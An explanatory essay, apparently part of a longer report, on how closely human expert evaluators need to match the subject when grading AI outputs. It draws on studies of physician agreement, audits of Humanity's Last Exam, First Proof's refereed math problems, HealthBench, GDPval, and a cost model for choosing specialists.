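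Physicians also agree fairly well on whether a short factual answer is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked answers from five AI systems as correct or incorrect. The questions were 200 fill-in-the-blank flashcards written for German medical students. On average, two physicians agreed 84.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61. If their mistakes were independent, the formula for two evaluators would put each physician's accuracy at about 91%. But the physicians could see the flashcard's answer, so an error on the card might have misled all ten.

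Eight of the ten physicians appear to work in neurology departments, although the questions covered medicine in general. They agreed much better on these questions than the psychiatrists did on replies within psychiatry, so what evaluators have to decide can matter more than how closely their field matches the subject. The same physicians hardly agreed on how difficult the questions were, with an alpha of 0.21. All physicians learn roughly the same facts, but how hard a question seems depends on what each of them remembers.

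The German physicians could also abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The typical physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The agreement figures exclude these abstentions and would presumably be lower if abstaining had not been allowed.

Agreement was lower on HealthBench, where the answers were longer and the criteria often called for a value judgement. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time. Since 77% of all verdicts were favourable, they would disagree about 35% of the time by chance, so their chance-corrected agreement was just under 0.4.

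Counselling experts were about as inconsistent as the psychiatrists. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, asked 15 experts to score 18 simulated Japanese-language counselling sessions in which one AI system played the counsellor and another played the client. A single expert's reliability was 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five scales, including empathy and overall quality. On the fifth, which concerned how well the counsellor handled the client's arguments against changing, it was only 0.03, probably because the simulated clients hardly resisted and so gave the experts little to judge. Reaching 0.8 on that scale would take about 130 experts, so making the clients more realistic would help more than adding experts.

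Averaging worked reasonably well on the other four scales, for which Kiuchi and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.79 to 0.84. Those values are for 15 raters, but each session had only eight to ten, and with nine the formula gives about 0.69 to 0.76. The averages still showed a clear difference between two versions of the counsellor. The same model scored 0.83 points higher for overall quality when it followed a structured prompt than when it had minimal instructions.

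These experts had not trained together on the scales and came from professions as different as medicine and career counselling, so they presumably disagreed partly over principles. Their averaged scores were still useful, which is a reason not to reject averaging based on evidence from three psychiatrists.

### When experts share an error

Evaluators can agree often and still be inaccurate. Two independent evaluators who were each right only 10% of the time would agree on 82% of items, the same rate as two who were each right 90% of the time. A more realistic danger is that experts who trained alike make the same mistakes. Suppose two evaluators are each right on 90% of items, but half of their mistakes come from a false belief that both learned in training. They agree on 90.5% of items, compared with 82% if their mistakes were independent, and both are wrong on 5.3%, compared with 1%. A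 majority vote can't be right on more than 95% of items, however many evaluators with the same training the developer adds.

Pooling opinions works best when people make different mistakes. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used online teaching cases and counted a response as correct if any of its top three diagnoses matched the case author's. Individual specialists were right on 66.3% of cases in their own specialty. The combined lists of two people from outside the specialty were right on 77.7% of cases, and the combined lists of nine such people were right on 85.5%. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) also found a benefit from pooling.

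By contrast, pooling barely helped the general pathologists in Piepkorn and colleagues' study, probably because they mostly erred in the same direction, so their errors tended not to be outvoted. Physicians who miss an open-ended diagnosis can give many different wrong answers, so they rarely agree on the same one.

Specialty made little difference on Barnett and colleagues' cases, since individuals from outside the specialty were right 63.9% of the time, almost as often as the specialists. This doesn't mean that a crowd of generalists can replace any specialist, because if a judgement depends on a fact that none of the generalists know, combining their answers won't supply it.

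The review *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making* describes research in which specialists differed systematically in their diagnoses, so narrowing a panel to one subspecialty could make shared errors more common.

### Consensus labels or preserved disagreement

Developers usually reduce several verdicts to one label by voting or averaging, but the label may not settle who was right. For most of the German flashcards, two physicians judged each answer, and a third voted if they had not reached a majority. The third vote produced a label for 91.6% of those unresolved answers. This high rate is unsurprising, because a third vote between two options always produces a majority unless someone abstains.

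Voting also treats everyone as equally able to judge. If a cardiologist and an oncologist approve the pregnant patient's plan and an obstetrician objects, a majority vote discards the verdict of the person who knows most about the fetus.

A system trained on consensus labels may not capture disagreement among the people who supplied them. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict raters' combined scores for AI answers. Its predicted scores for two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when raters agreed on which was better, and still differed by 1.34 points when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. A model that predicted a distribution of scores identified disputed comparisons more accurately.

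Some researchers would therefore keep every evaluator's label. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work showing that majority voting can under-represent some social groups, and work that treats the choice of method as a decision about values. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) calls it crucial to release individual labels, whether people disagree through error or judgement. It gives the example of experts who reached only low to moderate agreement when using a scheme for rating arguments that they had developed themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) surveys models that learn how particular people or groups tend to judge, and distinguishes these systematic differences from random variation, which a model can't learn.

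But keeping every label preserves mistakes along with legitimate differences. If an evaluator approves a treatment plan because they don't know about doxorubicin's lifetime dose limit, a system shouldn't learn from that approval.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a compromise for a different field, which is to classify each disagreement by its cause, adjudicate it, and store the original labels beside the result. If the evidence itself is ambiguous, the answer key should list several acceptable values or mark the item as ambiguous. Jafari and colleagues suggest measuring reliability separately for each criterion before deciding whether to average, asking experts to declare their clinical philosophy before they begin, and sending the most disputed items for closer human review.

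For specialist outputs, the compromise seems better than either extreme because a developer can correct errors, supply missing facts and rewrite ambiguous questions without pretending that everyone shares one standard. An expert in a still narrower field is unlikely to settle the disagreements that remain after those fixes. For example, the pregnant patient's choice to continue her pregnancy depended on what risk she found acceptable, and no specialist could have made that choice for her by knowing more medicine.

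## Matching reviewers to items: two large AI tests

Two large tests of AI systems matched reviewers to items very differently. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions with short answers, people with a graduate degree in roughly the right field reviewed each question, usually within five minutes. For the second round of First Proof, a series of tests in research mathematics, the author of each problem suggested referees who knew its subject, and 30 of them met for two days to grade 39 solutions. Auditors later disputed 15% to 29% of the exam answers they checked, while First Proof's referees rarely disagreed about a grade. Closer matching probably explains some of this difference, but the referees also had far more time and a different task.

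### Five minutes per question

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected from nearly 1,000 contributors. Each question has a short answer that a program can mark, using the contributor's own answer as the reference standard. Contributors first tried each question on several AI models and could submit it only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this check.

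Reviewers then picked questions in their own domain, and each question received one to three reviews in the first round. Organisers and the most thorough reviewers made the final selection in a second round. The organisers told reviewers to expect a question to take three to five minutes. Reviewers were supposed to check that the answer made sense, unless they lacked the knowledge or solving the question would take more than five minutes.

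One sample question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. It is labeled ecology, so an ecologist with a doctorate could reasonably choose to review it without having studied bird anatomy.

### How many answers are wrong

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* says that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and counted misleading answers as well as wrong ones.

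The organisers' own estimates are lower. Before release, expert reviewers checked a sample of 300 questions, and the authors could reply to any objection. The organisers removed or revised questions with faults like those the reviewers had found, then repeated the check on 300 more and found a disagreement rate of 15.4%. A separate check of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%, or 25% if every question with at least one dissenting reviewer was counted.

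The difference between 18% and 25% comes from the counting rule alone. For about 7 of every 25 questions that drew an objection, the other reviewers' judgments and the question author's reply overturned it. Phan and colleagues report several cases in which only one reviewer knew the decades-old paper or basic concept needed to confirm the answer. Loosely matched reviewers can therefore reject good answers as well as approve bad ones. An author who wants to keep a question might also talk a reviewer out of a valid objection, so the true rate could be above 18%.

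FutureHouse's 29% is also an imperfect measure of the exam's error rate, because the exam deliberately includes questions based on contributors' own experiments, and correct answers to those may conflict with the literature. Both groups had an interest in the result, since the organisers were defending their exam and FutureHouse was showing what its literature tools could do.

A later, larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), had experts examine all 2,500 questions with help from AI models. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Many revisions corrected only the explanation that accompanied an answer, which does not affect a model's score, so the 73% of questions that were revised or classed as uncertain cannot all be counted as faulty.

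The published scores allow a better estimate of the share of text questions whose wording or answer the experts changed. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.94 percentage points on those questions and 7.78 points on the full text set. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up about 7.78 / 29.94, or 26%, of the total. The same calculation for the other six models with published scores gives 24% to 29%.

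| Who checked | Questions | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | Answer conflicts with the literature | 29% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Any one reviewer objects | 25% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement after several reviews and the author's reply | about 18% |
| Organisers | Sample from all subjects | Disagreement after the author's reply | 15.4% |
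| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects, text only | Experts changed the question or answer | about 26% (calculated) |

The last figure includes some changes that only repaired notation, but it leaves out any errors among the 689 uncertain questions. The models' gains may overstate how much the answers improved, because AI models proposed some of the repairs and helped check them. Experts made the final choices, but a model is still more likely to agree with an answer that similar models helped write.

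These errors mattered little when the exam came out, because the best model scored only 13.4%. By the time the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) published *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, GPT-5 had reached 25.3%, and the best model in Zhai and colleagues' comparison scored about 40% on the original questions. If 18% of the answers are wrong, a system that is always right will score only 82%. But the seven models stayed in the same order after the corrections, except that two that had tied now had slightly different scores. Loose matching may therefore be good enough for a developer who wants to know which of two models is better, but not for one who wants to know how far a model falls short of experts.

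### Scope, time and incentives

The organisers excused reviewers for lack of time as well as lack of knowledge, so the errors may not all be due to reviewers who were too general. Zhai and colleagues' examples include both kinds of error. One question asked for the minimum number of disk operations in a database search, and the correct answer, 465, follows from a standard formula. A computer scientist could probably have checked it in twenty minutes. Another answer attributed a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye, to damage in the wrong part of the brainstem. A neurologist would presumably notice the mistake at once, but a biochemist might not.

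More time does not seem to be enough. Zhai and colleagues used two independent teams of experts and another group to settle the results, yet 28% of the questions remained uncertain. Most of their experts had a master's degree or doctorate in a matching discipline, which is still a fairly broad match. Each uncertain question now carries a tag that names the kind of specialist who might resolve it. However, some questions remain uncertain for other reasons. The team revised questions only in mathematics, computer science and three natural sciences, and it treated questions with subjective conventions cautiously.

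Incentives and the selection process also favoured errors. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and contributors of accepted questions could become co-authors. A question qualified only if the models' answers did not match the answer key, which could happen because the question was hard or because the key was wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer in the key, and no model gave the same wrong answer, all 3,500 would pass the test. They would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, so the error rate would rise from 5% to 27% before review began. After release, the organisers ran a bug bounty, which encouraged people to look for errors.

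The audits can't show how much each cause contributed. An organiser could test this with a few hundred questions whose errors are well established, randomly assigning reviewers to four groups that combine matching by degree or by specialty with a five-minute limit or no time limit. Overly broad matching would be the main problem if specialists caught most of the errors in five minutes, whereas lack of time would be the main problem if reviewers matched only by degree caught most of them without a limit.

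### Mathematicians without a grading scheme

In *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), 11 mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. They had solved the questions but kept their solutions encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions with AI. They set no formal grading scheme and at first assigned no referees, but they warned that a human expert would have to assess each answer because a question can have several correct proofs.

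OpenAI posted ten attempts, and its chief scientist said that six had a high chance of being correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Within a week the company withdrew its confidence in one of the six, the proof for problem 2, after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. In OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the researcher James Lee mentions that problems 4 and 6 came from fields familiar to many of the staff. OpenAI kept both on its list of probable successes. Lee does not mention representation theory, the field of problem 2.

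That fits the idea that people misjudge proofs outside their specialty, although it is only one case and outside experts gave the company feedback on some of its attempts. Other mathematicians had similar trouble. Several solutions looked credible at first, but experts soon questioned them. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet.

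### Referees for each problem

The second batch, in June 2026, had a formal grading process. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems on ten unpublished problems. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Academic teams built the other three, which are programs that call public models many times. One system returned nothing on one problem, leaving 39 solutions.

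The authors of each problem suggested mathematicians who were qualified to judge it, and the organisers recruited three per problem. Two or three of them read each solution, depending on how intricate it looked. The organisers replaced the systems' names with random animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, so referees did not know whose work they were reading. Referees were to give most weight to correctness and choose one of four grades:

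- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining disagreements are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** there are a few errors that are easy to correct.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but repairing a flaw would take significant effort.
- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The organisers told them to choose "minor" only if they were confident that a mathematician in the area could fix the gap, and would not need to see the correction themselves. Only a closely matched referee can apply this rule. The organisers also ruled that a comprehensible and correct proof must receive "minor revisions" or better, however poor its writing or citations.

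An editorial board turned the reports into one verdict per solution. It judged five essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to three, and rejected 19.

### A false step in Problem 5

Problem 5 shows the kind of error that close matching can catch. It involves a curve whose ends are fixed at zero. The curve smooths out as heat does, noise constantly shakes it, and it gets pushed upward wherever it touches zero. An invariant measure is a probability distribution over the curve's possible shapes that stays the same over time. The task was to prove or disprove that the curve has at most one invariant measure.

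ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented its solution, submission C, as a complete proof. It first showed that an invariant measure μ exists, which is correct and already known. The difficult part is to rule out a second one. For this the proof relied on absolute continuity, which here means that any set of shapes with probability zero under μ also has probability zero for the moving curve, averaged over time. The proof cited a published result as if it established this for every starting shape, but the result covers only almost every starting shape. There can be exceptions, as long as their total probability under μ is zero.

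A simpler example shows why those exceptions matter. A particle wanders at random in a house with two rooms but never leaves the room it starts in. Let μ be the invariant measure for a particle in room one. Absolute continuity holds from almost every starting point, because room two has probability zero under μ and so counts as an exception. But room two has its own invariant measure, so a proof that uses absolute continuity to rule out a second invariant measure has to cover every starting point, including those in sets with probability zero under μ.

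All three referees rejected the solution. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that the error "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate". A non-expert could miss it because the cited result exists, half of the proof is correct, and the mistake lies in the word "almost", which is harmless in many other arguments. The solution even called the faulty step its key point.

A specialist also had a reason to be suspicious. In a statement written before the test, one of the problem's authors mentioned a 2011 paper whose authors thought a property called strong Feller was out of reach for this equation. That property would normally close this kind of gap. A referee who knew the paper would have been surprised to see one citation resolve the difficulty. A mathematician from another field could have found the mismatch by comparing the proof with the cited result, but would first have needed a reason to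 check that citation rather than the others.

Close matching also helped reviewers recognize a good solution. Another system proved the result differently from the human authors and established a slightly stronger result along the way. All three referees called its proof essentially flawless. A reviewer who had only the authors' proof as an answer key might have marked it down for being different.

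### How much knowledge the other rejections needed

Not every bad solution needed a specialist to reject it. The published summaries of the 19 rejections describe faults that range from obvious to highly technical:

| What a reader needs | Fault |
|---|---|
| The solution's own text | Five solutions admitted that they were incomplete |
| The correct answer | Two solutions tried to prove the opposite of it |
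| The cited paper | One solution to Problem 4 quoted a theorem that nearly matched the problem, from a paper that does not contain it |
| General mathematical skill | Another solution to Problem 4 stated inequalities that can't hold at every scale, since enlarging the shapes by a factor c multiplies one side by c⁴ and the other by c⁵ |
| Knowledge of the specialty | One solution to Problem 10 invented a wrong definition of the property it was meant to prove |

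A mathematician from a neighbouring field, given the authors' answers, could therefore have rejected at least the first seven. Such a reader would be more likely to misjudge solutions that look complete. Referees repeatedly noticed that the AI systems explained routine steps in great detail but rushed the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". Random spot checks are likely to miss an error in one of those hard steps. If a proof has 40 steps and one is false, a reviewer who checks five at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding it, whereas a specialist can go straight to the step that should be hardest.

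Specialists also noticed borrowed work. On Problem 1, referees recognised a technique from papers that two solutions did not cite. On Problem 2, one solution adapted parts of a recent paper almost line by line without citing it, and even kept the letters that label the paper's diagrams. The mathematics was correct, so a reader who didn't know the paper might have given the system credit for originality.

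### How often the referees agreed

For 24 of the 39 solutions, the summaries of the referees' reports show whether the referees gave the same grade. They did for 22 of those (92%) and disagreed on the other two. The summaries for the remaining 15 solutions don't show what each referee recommended. Agreement across all 39 would be 56% if the referees disagreed on all 15, and 95% if they agreed on all 15. Two referees who picked grades at random, in the proportions that the editors awarded them, would agree about 35% of the time.

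In one of the two recorded disagreements, one referee rated a solution to Problem 1 "essentially flawless" and the other chose "minor revisions", mainly because some sentences were hard to follow. The other disagreement was about the mathematics. A solution to Problem 8 relied on a claim presented as known, but one of the two citations for it covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it. No referee could have settled the matter quickly, because the claim isn't in the literature.

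High agreement is also easier to reach when many solutions are plainly bad. Twelve of the 22 shared grades were rejections, including several of solutions with openly stated gaps. The referees were not fully independent either. They worked in the same building and could ask each other mathematical questions, though only for clarification, and the organisers told them to make their own judgements. Some summaries suggest they went further. In the summary for one solution to Problem 2, for instance, "the reviewers decided" not to lower the grade over a wrong citation. If one referee found the false step in Problem 5 and explained it to the others, three rejections would count as only one independent discovery of the error.

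### The third batch

First Proof kept this approach for its third batch in October 2026, again with about 30 referees. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Separate scores avoid a weakness of the earlier grades, where "minor revisions" could mean either a mathematical gap or a correct proof with missing citations. The organisers also introduced negative scores, so that a system would do better to return no answer than a wrong one.

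First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models ProofCouncil uses, solved seven by itself. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. But only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and about a third of ProofCouncil's received negative average scores for exposition. As the systems make fewer mathematical errors, referees may need to spend more time on long proofs that turn out to be right, and the remaining errors may be harder to find.

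### What the comparison leaves open

First Proof's referees had much more time than the exam's reviewers. If 30 people each worked two eight-hour days, they spent about 12 hours per solution. At that rate, checking all 2,500 exam questions would take about 30,000 hours, though a short answer usually needs less work than a proof. The referees also seem to have had the correct human solutions, since their reports compare the AI solutions with them. We therefore can't credit the low rate of disagreement to close matching alone.

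The way the organisers found referees could also hide errors, because problem authors naturally suggest people they know, who may share their assumptions and therefore their mistakes. One referee on Problem 2 complained that a solution cited related papers but not "mine". The missing paper was by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem, so he was apparently judging solutions to his own question. Few people could judge the mathematics better, but he also had a personal interest in whether the solutions cited him.

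Most importantly, no group of less closely matched mathematicians graded the same proofs. The organisers think a non-expert would struggle with Problem 5, which is plausible, but nobody measured how many non-experts would have approved the solution. First Proof could measure this in its next batch, planned for January 2027, by giving some solutions to a second set of referees before publishing any verdicts. For a problem like the one about the random curve, the second set might include a probabilist who works on other equations, an analyst who doesn't work on random processes, and an algebraist. If they had as much time as the first referees and no contact with them, their grades would show how quickly reliability falls as the match gets looser.

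## Dividing an evaluation among experts

Each First Proof referee judged whole solutions, which makes sense when an item belongs to one specialty. But the pregnant patient's treatment plan involves several specialties, and even an item from a single field can mix questions that need a specialist with questions that don't. A developer can therefore divide the judging of a single item by subject, claim, criterion or stage.

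### What each division needs

Dividing by subject means sending each whole item to someone who works in its field. The developer needs an accurate label for every item and an evaluator for every label. The method fails when a label is too broad, like the "ecology" label on the hummingbird question in Humanity's Last Exam, or when an item belongs to several fields.

Dividing by claim means breaking an output into separate statements and giving each to someone who can check it. A nurse could confirm from the patient's records that she has had 300 mg/m² of doxorubicin, a pharmacist could confirm the lifetime limit, and an obstetrician could check the replacement for lisinopril. This method matches experts to the material most closely. But someone has to extract the claims, and no expert is asked about claims the plan should have made but didn't. Checking claims one at a time also won't show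 whether they fit together.

When a developer divides an evaluation by criterion, each evaluator reads the whole output but scores only some of its qualities. A cardiologist might score whether a treatment plan is safe for the heart, while a nurse scores how clearly it explains the next steps. The criteria have to cover the faults that matter, and evaluators have to interpret each criterion the same way.

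Dividing by stage usually means that a generalist screens the outputs quickly, then a specialist reads the ones the generalist flags. This saves specialists' time, but they never see the faulty items the generalist cleared. If a generalist flags 80% of faulty plans and a specialist recognises 95% of those, together they catch only 76%, fewer than the specialist would catch alone. Screening is safest when it covers something a generalist can judge, such as whether the plan is complete enough to evaluate.

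### HealthBench: one criterion at a time

OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of how well AI systems answer health questions, divides the judging by criterion. It has 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, averaging about 11 criteria. A criterion is worth up to 10 points if it describes something a good answer should contain, and as little as −10 if it describes an error. An AI grader decides which criteria an answer meets. The answer's score is the total points for those criteria divided by the highest possible total.

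To check the AI grader, OpenAI had 186 of the physicians judge whether answers met 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas report that 94% of these cases were judged by exactly two physicians. The two disagreed on 19% of cases about expressing uncertainty and 30% of cases about asking the user for more information. On a measure that weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally, where 1 is perfect, physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 when compared with one another, depending on the topic. The AI grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.71 overall.

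Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing the strictest and most lenient physicians would change little. Specialist knowledge could still matter, because a cardiologist who judges heart cases better than other physicians, without being stricter in general, would add to the 82% of variation that neither the physician nor the criterion explained.

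Later work found a weakness in how the physicians had divided the writing. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 of the conversations for use in Japan. More than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics rather than from translation or national differences. One rubric awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and also deducted 10 for stopping it. Another deducted 8 points for first-aid instructions that a good answer should include. Hisada and colleagues attribute the contradictions to several physicians writing criteria that nobody then reconciled.

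In their own procedure, a language model drafted the changes to each rubric, and one physician was responsible for revising the whole rubric. Two physicians who had not worked on it then reviewed every criterion separately, and a group centred on physicians settled the disputes. Both reviewers approved 93.6% of the criteria. They also judged whether an AI answer met each criterion, and agreed on about 76% of those judgements (kappa 0.51).

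The Japanese version also shows that the right scope can depend on where an expert works. For a conversation about chest pain, the original rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 AI answers to the Japanese translation met that criterion. After the physicians changed the number to 119, Japan's ambulance line, 48 of the same answers met it. An expert on chest pain could therefore write a criterion that penalises correct advice in another country.

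HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, follows a more formal sequence. One physician writes the conversation and rubric, another reviews them, and a final adjudication resolves ambiguities. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) also collected physicians' answers to compare with those of the AI systems. They matched the physicians to each task by specialty and gave them unlimited time and web access.

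### GDPval: one occupation at a time

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) divides its evaluation by subject, treating each occupation as a subject. Its 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a legal document or a sales forecast, come from 44 occupations. Each occupation had at least five experts, and the experts had an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, people from the relevant occupation compared AI systems' work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each system attempted a task three times, and three graders judged each attempt.

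Grading was expensive. A grader's first assessment of a task took 109 minutes on average, worth about $86 at typical wages, while a professional took 404 minutes to do the task, worth $361. A single grader's opinion thus cost about a quarter as much as the work being graded.

GDPval's graders agreed 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues did not correct this figure for chance. Two graders who chose at random but favoured AI work equally often would agree at least 50% of the time by this measure, so the corrected figure is at most (0.71 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.42. HealthBench's physicians reached just under 0.4. GDPval's graders judged whole pieces of work and HealthBench's physicians judged single criteria, so these results don't suggest that splitting a judgement into criteria is enough to make experts agree, though the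 tasks are too different for a firmer comparison.

An occupation is a fairly broad field. GDPval's experts came from different subspecialties within their occupations, and a lawyer who handles technology disputes may know little about divorce law. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts reassess work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's, and in 23% of the new ratings the expert preferred GPT-5's work. Matching graders to tasks by subspecialty might reduce such reversals, but probably not by much, because graders also considered style and formatting, and two lawyers with identical practices can disagree about those.

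GDPval checked the tasks themselves in stages. A generalist confirmed that each task followed the project's rules, then someone from the occupation checked that it was realistic and that a colleague could complete it. A third reviewer worked with the task's author until the task met the project's standards. The generalist never had to judge the professional content, so the first stage avoided the risk of a non-expert misjudging it.

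The later conference version, *GDPval* (2026), describes the tasks more narrowly, as "knowledge-work tasks". The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a later variant that uses AI models as judges. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the company replaced its single AI judge with a rotating panel of three in June 2026. That limits the effect of any one model's quirks, although the three could still make the same mistakes.

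### Different criteria, different experts

Experts can agree more about one quality of an output than about another. Mohsin (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*, had five annotators rate AI answers about the annual reports of seven large American technology companies. Averaged over the five AI systems, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.08 for relevance, 0.04 for factual accuracy, and 0.02 for both clarity and completeness.

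That order is plausible, since an annotator can check a fact against the report but has to decide alone what counts as clear. But all the values are close to 0, the level expected by chance, and for two of the five systems the annotators agreed more on clarity than on accuracy. Nearly all the average scores were around 4 out of 5, so the answers may have been too similar for anyone to rank consistently. The study is weak evidence that some criteria are easier to judge than others.

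*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) provides much stronger evidence. Three experts rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They used three frameworks from earlier research and one introduced in the paper, with 21 criteria in total. Agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 on a version of kappa that treats small differences as partial agreement. The table gives the median for some of the criteria.

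| What the experts judged | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Whether the response gave practical advice | 0.77 |
| Whether it explored the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 |
| Whether it encouraged the person to say more | 0.69 |
| Whether it paraphrased to show understanding | 0.43 |
| Whether it communicated an understanding of the person's feelings | 0.29 |

The experts agreed most on things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and less when they had to infer what the supporter intended or how the other person would feel.

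High agreement among experts on a criterion doesn't mean that cheaper evaluators will judge it the same way. Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from crowdworkers. Across the 21 criteria, the experts' agreement with one another correlated at only 0.17 with their agreement with the crowd. A developer who wants to give the easy criteria to cheaper evaluators has to test those evaluators on each criterion directly.

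Some criteria overlap too much to be worth dividing among experts. In two of the frameworks, the other scores predicted more than 90% of the variation in 11 of the 12 criteria. For example, one framework had separate criteria for whether a person would feel understood, validated, affirmed and accepted. Hiring a different expert for each would add cost but little information.

Specialists can also write criteria for less specialised people or programs to apply. The coders in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written answers to medical questions, had no clinical expertise. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 judge medical accuracy, using criteria that HealthBench's physicians had written.

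Dividing an evaluation among experts works better if the criteria are specific. In *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026), three AI graders of different ability scored pairs of correct and false medical answers. With one generic rubric, success depended heavily on which grader applied it. The gap between graders narrowed when the criteria named particular facts, because the graders needed less medical knowledge of their own. The same should hold for people, such as a general physician who checks a plan's total doxorubicin dose against a limit stated in the rubric.

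### Finding the right width

A developer can measure how narrow the scope needs to be for a given criterion:

1. Collect items with known answers, for instance by planting faults in good plans. The narrowest specialists' opinions should not serve as the answers, because that group would then look best automatically.
2. Have evaluators at several distances from the specialty judge the same items, with equal time and no contact. How often someone handles such cases is probably a better measure of distance than a job title.
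3. Plot each group's accuracy against its distance.
4. Moving from the broadest group inward, stop when the next gain in accuracy is worth less than it costs.

If a wrong verdict costs the developer L, a narrower group is worth hiring when

(accuracy of narrower group − accuracy of broader group) × L > extra cost per verdict

Suppose the items are treatment plans for pregnant women with heart disease, and L is $1,000. All the numbers in this table are invented.

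| Evaluators | Accuracy | Cost per verdict | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General physicians | 70% | $40 | $300 | $340 |
| Cardiologists | 84% | $90 | $160 | $250 |
| Cardiologists who specialise in pregnancy | 88% | $240 | $120 | $360 |

Using cardiologists instead of general physicians avoids $140 of errors per plan for an extra $50. Using subspecialists instead of cardiologists avoids another $40 but costs another $150, so the developer should choose cardiologists. But general physicians would be the best choice if a wrong verdict cost less than about $357 ($50 / 0.14), and subspecialists if it cost more than $3,750 ($150 / 0.04). The cost might be that low for a developer comparing two draft systems, and that high for one about to release a medical product.

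The result can also differ by criterion within the same plan. All three groups might be equally accurate at checking the doxorubicin total, in which case general physicians should do it. The gap between general physicians and the cardiologists might be much wider than 14 points when they judge whether the patient's heart can tolerate the pregnancy.

If each group gives only 200 independent verdicts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points on the 14-point gap and 7 on the 4-point gap, so a test that small can't establish that the subspecialists have any advantage. The mix of items also matters, as it did for skin lesions, because a test made up of hard cases would exaggerate the value of narrow specialists for routine work. If approving a dangerous plan does far more harm than rejecting a good one, the developer should count the two kinds of error separately.

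### Whether rubrics lose the judgement of the whole

One objection to dividing by criterion is that an output can satisfy every item on a list and still be bad. Farrow and colleagues tested a version of this by having OpenAI's o3 model answer questions from three medical benchmarks, including HealthBench and HealthBench Professional. Another model inserted a single error into each answer, and the researchers compared the rubric scores before and after. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored almost the same as the safe original.

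On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. If ties count as half, the original beat the faulty version 60% of the time on HealthBench. A rate of 50% would mean that the scores don't distinguish the two versions. HealthBench Professional was close to 50%, perhaps because it has only about two criteria per question on average. Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, each read some of 117 pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

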